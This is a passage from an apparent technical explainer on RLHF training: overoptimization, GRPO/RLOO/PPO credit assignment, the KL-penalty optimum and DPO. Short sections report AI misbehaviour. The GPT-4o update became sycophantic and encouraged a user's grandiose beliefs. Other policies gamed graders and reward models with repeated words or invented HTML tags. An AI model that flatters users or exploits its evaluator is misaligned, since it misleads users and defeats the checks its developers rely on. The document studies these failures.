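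Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of policies trained this way.

These experiments with gold models measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which was the problem with the copied summaries. Both problems seem to have occurred in a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version agreed with almost anything. It encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. According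 to Lambert, the ratings had outweighed the main rewards during training. The standard tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the update. Expert testers had noticed that something felt off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement that could have blocked the release.

The usual safeguards are to stop training early, to collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses, and to use a KL penalty.

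### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL* that preference training lacks what makes reinforcement learning powerful. He compared it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by playing games and training on whether it won. If its developers had used human preferences instead, they would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which looked better, and trained a reward model on perhaps 100,000 answers. AlphaGo would then have learned to reach positions that look good to people.

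Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. The goal is to win, and people can misjudge whether a position helps do that. Worse, a program searching for high scores would soon find positions that the reward model rates highly but that are unlike any in its training data. He said the same happens with language models, which after too much training may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it as excellent. Adding such examples to the reward model's training data fixes those cases, but the policy then finds others. Developers therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving.

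Preference training is still reinforcement learning by the usual definition, since the policy gradient works the same way wherever the reward comes from. Karpathy's stronger claim is about how far such training can go, and the over-optimization experiments support it. They also suggest that the limit can be raised, because larger reward models and more comparisons both postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining on fresh labels should also raise the final quality, but they did not test this.

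The main reply is that many tasks have no equivalent of winning at Go, as Karpathy acknowledged. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about a software installation. For some of these tasks, human judgment is a large part of the goal. A joke fails if nobody finds it funny, even if a program scores it highly. Ziegler and colleagues' cheerfulness task tests this directly. They trained one policy on the review classifier, an automatic measure of positive sentiment, and another on 5,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the second policy's text in 77% of cases. For tasks defined by people's reactions, this answers Karpathy's first reason but not his second, because the reward model still only approximates those reactions.

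Karpathy also explained that preference training helps in practice because people can judge text more easily than they can write it. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, for example, but they can pick the best of several. Comparisons therefore let a model learn from labellers' judgments of text they could not have written themselves. He added that a reward model good enough to detect invented facts can teach the policy to avoid them.

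His post also said that no one had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. A month later OpenAI released o1, which, according to Willison (2025), started the spread of training on verifiable rewards to nearly every major laboratory. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described this training as the main new stage that developers had added to the established recipe that year. Models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles had learned to break problems into intermediate steps and try different approaches without being shown how. One of his four examples from 2024, rewriting Java code in Python, now looks like a checkable task, since a program can run both versions and compare the results.

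Verifiable rewards have not removed the gaming he described. Lambert reports that models trained on checkable and agentic tasks sometimes exploit the grader or the test software instead of solving the problem. Summaries and jokes still have no simple check. Developers can use another language model to grade them, but this brings back a learned scorer with its own errors. Ackermann and colleagues tested such a judge on school mathematics, where they could check its grades. The judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given each problem with the correct answer and graded responses from 1 to 5. Without any safeguard, a policy of the same size trained on these grades fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it reached 55.5%. When trained with the rule-based check and no penalty, it reached 72.9%. In another run, a smaller policy filled its answers with brackets and invented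 HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

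## Is the action one token or the whole response?

A reward model scores a finished response, but the language model writes it one token at a time. A training algorithm can treat either each token or the whole response as an action. Reinforcement learning researchers call the whole-response version a contextual bandit, in which an agent receives a context (here, the prompt), picks one option and gets a reward, and the episode ends. When one response gets one final score, the two views lead to the same update. The updates differ when an algorithm estimates how much each token contributed to the reward, or when it reuses responses from an older version of the model.

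### Why the two gradients agree

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

In the toy tree above, the response "yes" has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and ln 0.48 = ln 0.6 + ln 0.8, or −0.73 = −0.51 − 0.22.

If the whole response is one action with reward R, the REINFORCE update is

(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

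If each token is an action, the update is

Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

With no discount and no reward before the end, the return Gₜ equals R at every token. If the baseline b depends only on the prompt, the factor R − b is the same for every token and moves outside the sum. The sum that remains is the gradient of log π(y | x), so the per-token and whole-response updates are identical for every sampled response.

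This identity no longer holds when single tokens earn rewards. Jang (2026) works through this case in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his podcast claim that treating tokens as separate actions makes the updates noisier. Suppose three tokens earn rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The whole-response update multiplies every token's gradient by the total, 3. The token-level update multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the rewards from that token onward, which gives 3, 2 and 2. The second token could not have affected the reward of 1 that came before it, so including that reward only adds noise. The two updates agree on average, but the token-level one varies less.

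Longer responses make the updates noisier in both views. The variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of its parts, and a response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. In the worst case, where the tokens' contributions tend to rise and fall together, the variance grows with the square of the length. Jang says laboratories still score whole responses because nobody has a good way to score single tokens, and because some qualities, such as whether code passes its tests, belong to the whole response.

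### Group baselines

Two popular algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO, give each response a single advantage. Both sample several responses to a prompt and use their scores to set the baseline, so neither needs a second network to predict rewards.

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from each response's score. That average is 1/3 for a correct response and 2/3 for a wrong one, so their advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, which is 1/2, and divides by their standard deviation, also 1/2, so a correct response gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage.

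Without the division, GRPO's advantages would be ±1/2. Lambert shows that multiplying these by a constant, here 4/3, gives RLOO's values. The division changes how much weight each prompt gets. If only one response in 16 is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of +1 and GRPO gives it +3.87. GRPO therefore puts more weight than RLOO on a rare success on a hard problem, and also on a rare failure on an easy one. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, both methods give every token an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

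### Credit for a single token

Credit assignment means deciding which actions deserve credit for a reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, does this with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each partial response. The critic is usually another copy of the language model. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for the mathematics prompt, still predicts 0.5 after the first token of a correct four-token answer, and predicts 0.9 after the second. The second token gets credit for the 0.4 increase.

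| Advantage for a correct answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| GRPO | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Critic: final reward minus the estimate before the token | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Critic: change in the estimate at the token | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 |

PPO's λ setting blends the last two rows. At λ = 1, PPO uses the final reward minus the estimate, and at λ = 0, it uses the change in the estimate.

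A critic helps most when a response contains both good and bad tokens. Suppose another response makes the same good choice at the second token, then a mistake that lowers the critic's estimate from 0.9 to 0. The changes in the estimate give the good token +0.4 and the mistake −0.9, while RLOO gives both −0.67. RLOO still makes the good token more likely on average, because responses with it succeed more often than those without it. An accurate critic produces the same average update with less noise, but an inaccurate one can move token probabilities in the wrong direction when λ is low. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but do not change the average update.

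Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested this trade-off in preference training on dialogue and summarisation. With PPO, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. A basic policy gradient that gave each token the return from that point on beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. Treating the whole response as one action preserved performance and sped up learning, so they concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in preference training. They argue that a pretrained model's updates are less noisy than those of an agent that starts from random behavior, because the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so there is little to gain from accepting a critic's errors to reduce noise further.

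Results on mathematics suggest that poor critics are a large part of the reason. *VinePPO* compared PPO's critic with values averaged over repeated restarts, and found that the critic ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. Replacing only the critic with these averages gave better results than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The modified method also reached their best scores up to three times sooner, even though each round of training usually took longer. Most steps in a solution hardly changed the chance of success, so giving every token equal credit rewards or punishes much text that made little difference.

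Good token-level credit can therefore beat whole-response credit, at least on reasoning problems, but it is hard to get. A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles training memory. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) leave critics out because they found no general, scalable way to make them reliable. Yang and colleagues describe methods without a critic as the default for language models, which reverses the usual practice in reinforcement learning. They add that critics have shown clear benefits on long chains of reasoning, where a single score must cover thousands of tokens.

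### Reusing old responses

The two views also differ when a developer makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the current policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. They also clip the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a good response has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, so training on that batch stops raising the token's probability but continues to raise those of the other tokens in the response.

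Clipping token by token affects rare tokens most. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never exceed a ratio of 1.11, so a limit of 1.2 never stops it from rising, while one that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Lambert notes that this can prevent a model from learning an important reasoning step that initially has a low probability. An alternative, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Two tokens with ratios of 1.3 and 0.9 have a mean of 1.08, which is below 1.2, so both are still updated.

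The exact correction for a whole response would be the product of its token ratios, and token-level algorithms don't use it. Zheng and colleagues show that they approximate it. If each ratio is 1 plus a small amount δₜ, then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

For 100 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. For the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, but the approximation gives only 11. The token-level update is therefore a good substitute for the whole-response update only while the policy stays close to the version that generated the responses.

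Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When they made one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with a correction for differences between the generating and training programs was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, they also needed to use clipping and make the model reuse the same subnetworks during training. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on preferences, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. The difference between the two views here depends on how much the model has changed since it generated the responses.

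### Spreading the final score over the tokens

A reward model can supply a reward for each token even if it was trained only on whole responses. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives these rewards from the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's final calculation. The method, called Attention Based Credit, divides the response's score among its tokens in proportion to their weights. If a response scores 2 and its four tokens have weights of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, their rewards are 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The reward model already computes the weights when it scores the response, so the method adds almost no computation.

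They compared it with the usual single reward at the end and with an even split over the tokens. All three used PPO. The table gives the average reward during training:

| Task | Attention Based Credit | Single final reward | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

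On film reviews, the method matched the best reward from ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. When the researchers required reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, training with a single final reward often collapsed, while both ways of spreading the reward stayed stable. The dialogue model trained with attention weights beat the one trained with a final reward in 69% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic evaluation.

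On dialogue, most of the improvement came from giving PPO's critic a reward at every token. Splitting the reward evenly across tokens gained 0.66 over a single final reward, and the attention weights added only 0.11 more. The weights did matter on film reviews, where the even split did worse than a single final reward. The method also gives every token a reward of the same sign, so an insult that draws a lot of attention in an otherwise good response gets a large share of the credit.

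The token rewards add up to the original score, and Chan and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the token rewards is also optimal for the original score. However, the updates during training can differ. In the four-token example, the returns from each token onward are 2, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2, while a single final reward gives a return of 2 at every token. The last token has a return of only 0.2, even though a different last token might have changed the whole score. Jang's reason for ignoring earlier rewards does not apply here, because those rewards are shares of a score that depends on later tokens.

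No division of the score follows from the human choices themselves. As *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out, the Bradley–Terry model of whole responses does not model preferences between partial ones. A labeller who prefers one summary to another has not said which words made the difference. (A policy trained with a KL penalty does contain token-level credit of a kind, which the next section derives.)

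### "RL in Name Only?"

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that treating each token as a separate action makes no difference when every token gets the same credit, at least in GRPO as developers use it to train models on problems with checkable answers. They note that this setup assumes that a state is only the sequence of past actions, and that the reward arrives at the end and the algorithm spreads it evenly over the tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, writing a response amounts to assembling one option in a contextual bandit, and GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning.

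The reduction starts from GRPO's objective without the KL penalty and assumes that every ratio lies within the clipping range. The advantage is the same for every token in a response, so it can be moved outside the sum over tokens. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the responses to a prompt is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The update raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones.

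The simplified method is called filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and a program marks each response correct or wrong. The method drops prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. The model then trains on the remaining responses, with a fixed weight of 0.5 on both correct and wrong ones, and the cycle repeats. One variant trains only on the correct responses, and another only on the wrong ones.

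The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by two sizes of Qwen-2.5:

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
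| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct and wrong | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Filtered, correct only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

The results were also close on larger models. Qwen3-8B went from 65.3% on GSM8K to 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with the filtered method. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct reached 82.4%, 81.9% and 83.7%, in the same order, but these scores are weaker evidence because it scored only 0.07% before training, implausibly low for a model already tuned for mathematics. The checker was probably rejecting the format of its answers. If so, all three methods may mainly have taught it a format.

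### How far the argument holds

The same update can be described as supervised learning or as reinforcement learning. The filtered method weights correct responses by +0.5 and wrong ones by −0.5, which is what REINFORCE gives with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. The method is therefore a policy gradient algorithm, apart from the discarded prompts and the averaging over tokens. It also keeps GRPO's probability ratios and clipping.

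Other papers have derived parts of the result separately. *NFT* (2025) starts from supervised learning, adds a loss for wrong answers, and proves that the resulting gradient equals GRPO's when the responses come from the current policy. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) puts the KL penalty and clipping back into GRPO and finds that the update is still a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, in which clipping removes some tokens from the update and the penalty adjusts the weights. The general form therefore holds without these two simplifications, but the weights are no longer just one fixed value for right answers and another for wrong ones.

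That simple version also needs binary rewards, which preference training lacks. If a reward model scores four responses 3, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages before any division are +2, 0, −1 and −1. These scores don't sort the responses into correct and wrong, and a filter that kept the top two would treat 3 and 1 alike. The update is still a weighted sum of log-probabilities, but the weights now reflect differences in quality that a right-or-wrong label can't express.

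Dropping the KL penalty did little harm in these experiments, where its strength was only 0.001 and a program checked the answers. Dropping it can do a lot of harm when the reward is learned. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because models trained against a reward model become less coherent without it, and Ackermann and colleagues' policy collapsed when it was trained on a judge's grades without any safeguard.

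The assumption about clipping is exactly true only for the first update on a batch. Samineni and colleagues split each batch of 64 prompts into groups of 8, so the policy had changed several times by the end of a batch. Both methods used clipping, so their similar scores don't show that clipping was unnecessary. Clipping may matter more for wrong responses, because a token's probability can't rise above 1 but its log-probability can fall without limit.

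On Countdown, the larger Qwen-2.5 model solved 65.9% of problems when it trained on both correct and wrong responses, and 53.6% when it trained on correct ones alone. The smaller model did better without the wrong responses, so their value depends on the model. Training only on wrong responses worked surprisingly well on GSM8K but failed completely on Countdown, perhaps because the untrained models almost never solved a Countdown problem, and making failures less likely does not show a model which alternative is right. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) notes that negative training also penalizes every token of a wrong answer, including any correct steps.

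Every version also trained on fresh samples from the current model, so the experiments do not show that GRPO is equivalent to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. The source of the examples also affects how much a model forgets, as a later section explains. Because each round samples from a changed model, repeated rounds can reach responses that the original model would almost never have written. Samineni and colleagues suggest that current methods may only refine abilities the base model already has, which may be true but does not follow from the form of the update.

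Models with similar scores on the training task can also perform differently on other tasks. After training on GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 84.6% on that test with GRPO and 83.5% with the filtered method. On MATH-500, a harder set that neither run trained on, GRPO lowered its score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the filtered method raised it to 49.4%. With the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on MATH-500, by 33.0% to 30.2%. If the two methods were equivalent in practice, the choice of 500 problems would be very unlikely to produce the 3-billion-parameter model's 15-point gap.

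The strongest part of the argument concerns giving every token equal credit, but this is a choice, even when states consist of past actions. One can describe a scrambled Rubik's cube by its starting position and the turns made so far, and treat a whole sequence of turns as one action, but it still helps to know that a particular turn brought the cube closer to the solution. Partial responses also differ in their chances of success, and VinePPO measures those differences by restarting from them. Equal credit gives the correct gradient on average, but it makes individual estimates noisy.

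*RL in Name Only?* says in its NeurIPS 2025 listing's abstract that the process "doesn't quite need" the GRPO apparatus, but that reinforcement learning more broadly could still be a great tool for language models. Another version of the abstract describes GRPO more narrowly, as an on-policy variant of supervised learning.

### Why responses grow longer

Models trained with GRPO often write longer responses as training goes on. DeepSeek, which introduced the algorithm, interpreted this growth in its R1 model as a sign that the model was learning to check and revise its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute it to the way GRPO averages over tokens. The standard version divides each response's update by its length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000.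 Correct answers are reinforced more per token when they are short.

Their measurements on Countdown fit this account. As the larger Qwen-2.5 model trained with GRPO, its correct answers became only slightly longer, while its wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially. The filtered method showed the same pattern only when it used wrong responses.

This makes the wrong responses a likely cause, but the experiment did not test the division by length separately. That would require training with the wrong responses but without the division. Problem difficulty may also explain some of the growth, because as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may lead to longer attempts. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so the experiment is also weak evidence about reasoning models that write tens of thousands.

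If the division is responsible, developers can remove it without abandoning equal credit or the token-level view. Lambert notes that the division comes from common practice, not from the formal derivation. Two variants of GRPO give tokens in long and short responses equal weight: Dr. GRPO divides each response's loss by the same constant, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch.

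### When the action is a turn

The reduction to a contextual bandit applies to a model that writes one response and stops. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each complete turn of an agent as one action. When the agent takes several turns, messages and tool outputs arrive between actions, so the process is a standard Markov decision process again. An agent that searches for a flight and then books one has made two decisions, and a single score for the whole episode does not show which one deserves the credit.

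## What does the KL penalty make the model aim for?

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 against the review classifier without a KL penalty, so nothing kept the policy near its starting point. Its average score reached about +8. The score is the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive, so +8 corresponds to a 99.97% probability. But the text was gibberish, and the model continued three unrelated passages from books with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier had been trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, which didn't teach it to give low scores to text that wasn't English.

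The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks, it was also meant to keep the text coherent.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The strength β is the price of one nat in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves 10 nats away has to gain more than 1 unit of average reward to come out ahead.

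A single formula gives the policy that maximizes J:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive the formula, write out the KL divergence, so that J becomes the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so the two terms combine into −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))]. The denominator is Z(x) × π*, which gives

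J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximizes the objective. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to matching a target distribution that the reward, the reference model and β determine before training starts.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

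| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the numerators are 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2, but its KL divergence of 2.30 nats would reduce the net to −0.30. The unchanged reference model has a net of 0.40, and the optimum has a net of 0.68.

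Adding a constant to all three rewards still changes nothing, and doubling them has the same effect as halving β. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ needs a reward about 6.9 higher to become as likely as one that the reference model writes almost every time.

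*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two terms. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to that output. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for entropy alone. The policy still wrote gibberish, in slightly more varied forms, and still scored about +8. This suggests that the coherence came from the second term, which favors text the reference model is likely to write.

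### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, the prior favors A over C by 7 to 1. At β = 1, C's higher reward favors C by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the two end up nearly equally likely. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian updates.

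This reading justifies the penalty even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would still put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The reading also covers strict rules. If the evidence is 0 for any response that contains a curse word and 1 for all others, the update removes the responses with curse words and leaves the rest in their original proportions. If only A contained a curse word, B would end up with two thirds of the probability and C with one third.

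The formula also separates the choice of a target from the problem of reaching it. One can approximate the same target without training by sampling many responses from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues used this method to estimate the best reward available at each distance from the reference model. After 2 million episodes, their trained policies were still well short of that estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap. The formula describes where training would end if it converged, but a real run may stop well before that.

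Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximizing reward without a penalty makes language models degenerate, and that a method outside reinforcement learning, which minimizes a different divergence, gets comparable results. They conclude that matching a target distribution explains the success. Their argument is a good reason to choose the target deliberately, but it doesn't make the policy gradient a worse way to reach it. They concede that their view doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing settings.

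Another difficulty is that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty gets more reward from the reward model, but no more true reward.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum can also be solved for the reward:

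r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.68 for A, 0.32 for B and 1.32 for C. Each is the response's reward (0, 1 or 2) minus log Z(x), which is 0.68. Computing Z(x) for a real prompt would require a sum over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

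Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this cancellation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and samples nothing from the policy during training. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, and minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

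where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. β determines how far the policy has to move to predict a given preference. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for the predicted preference to reach 73%.

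In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and dialogue. In theory, DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning have the same optimum if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, there is plenty of comparison data and the model can represent the solution. With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to responses in the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy currently generates.

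During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, gives a reason. The log-ratio, averaged over responses from the reference model, equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the three-response example at β = 1, this average is −0.28. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses are typical of what it writes, and their probability falls on average. Some of the lost probability can go to responses that no labeller has compared.

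### Charges for each token

The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits into a separate charge for each:

−β log[π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe how open-source versions of PPO use this. Every token gets its own charge, and the last token also gets the reward model's score for the whole response. With β = 0.1 and a score of 2, a three-token response might look like this:

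| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| KL charge | −0.11 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Total reward | −0.11 | 0 | 2.02 |

The third token slightly raises the reward because the policy is less likely to write it than the reference model is. Such increases can outweigh the penalties on other tokens in a single response, but not on average, because a KL divergence is never negative. The penalties also depend on the policy's current probabilities, so the reward for the same text changes during training, unlike the points in an Atari game.

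### The optimum for a single token

A token can be worth its charge because of what it makes possible later. The optimal probability of each token therefore depends on the value V*(s) of a partial response, defined as the highest total of future reward minus future charges that any policy can expect from there. With s′ as the state after token a,

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp[(r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s))/β]

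V*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) × exp[(r(s, a) + V*(s′))/β]

The value of a finished response is zero. Researchers call V* a soft value because it lies between the average reward the reference model would get and the highest reward available. It approaches the average when β is large and the highest reward when β is small.

In the toy tree for "Is it raining?", let the original probabilities be the reference and β = 0.5. After "yes", the soft value is 0.92, between the average reward of 0.85 and the maximum of 1. At the prompt, the soft value is 0.71, so the optimal probability of starting with "yes" is 0.6 × exp[(0.92 − 0.71)/0.5], or about 0.90. The probability of ending the response after "yes" rises from 0.8 to 0.94. The probability of the complete response "yes" therefore rises from 0.48 to 0.85, as in the whole-response formula, so the target is the same whether the action is a token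 or a whole response.

### Logits as a Q-function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With the penalty included, Rafailov and colleagues define it as Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V*(s′). The optimal policy is then

π*(a | s) = exp[(Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β]

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives each token a raw score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. *From r to Q* concludes that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-function for some token-level reward.

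We can infer little about a model's quality from the result alone, because it holds even for an untrained model. Rafailov and colleagues note that the corresponding reward may not be well behaved. The result is more useful after DPO, which fits that reward to human choices.

The fitted reward also assigns credit to individual tokens. For the optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), its immediate reward plus the change in soft value. In the toy tree, the first token "yes" gets +0.21 and the end token gets +0.08, although the scorer gave the full reward of 1 at the end. As with the split by attention weights, many other divisions fit the same comparisons.

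Rafailov and colleagues looked for this credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. One post was about a job applicant who was offered $38,000. They changed its summary to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The model's log-ratios changed for the tokens giving the false salary and job level, but hardly changed for the other tokens. The example is encouraging, but they examined only a few summaries by eye.

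They also tested whether searching for a high-probability response finds a high-reward one, as it should if the policy's probabilities encode future reward. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, a method known as beam search, improved win rates by 10–15% over taking the most probable token each time. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, probably because the search had begun to find summaries that the learned reward wrongly scored highly.

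### Reinforced Token Optimization

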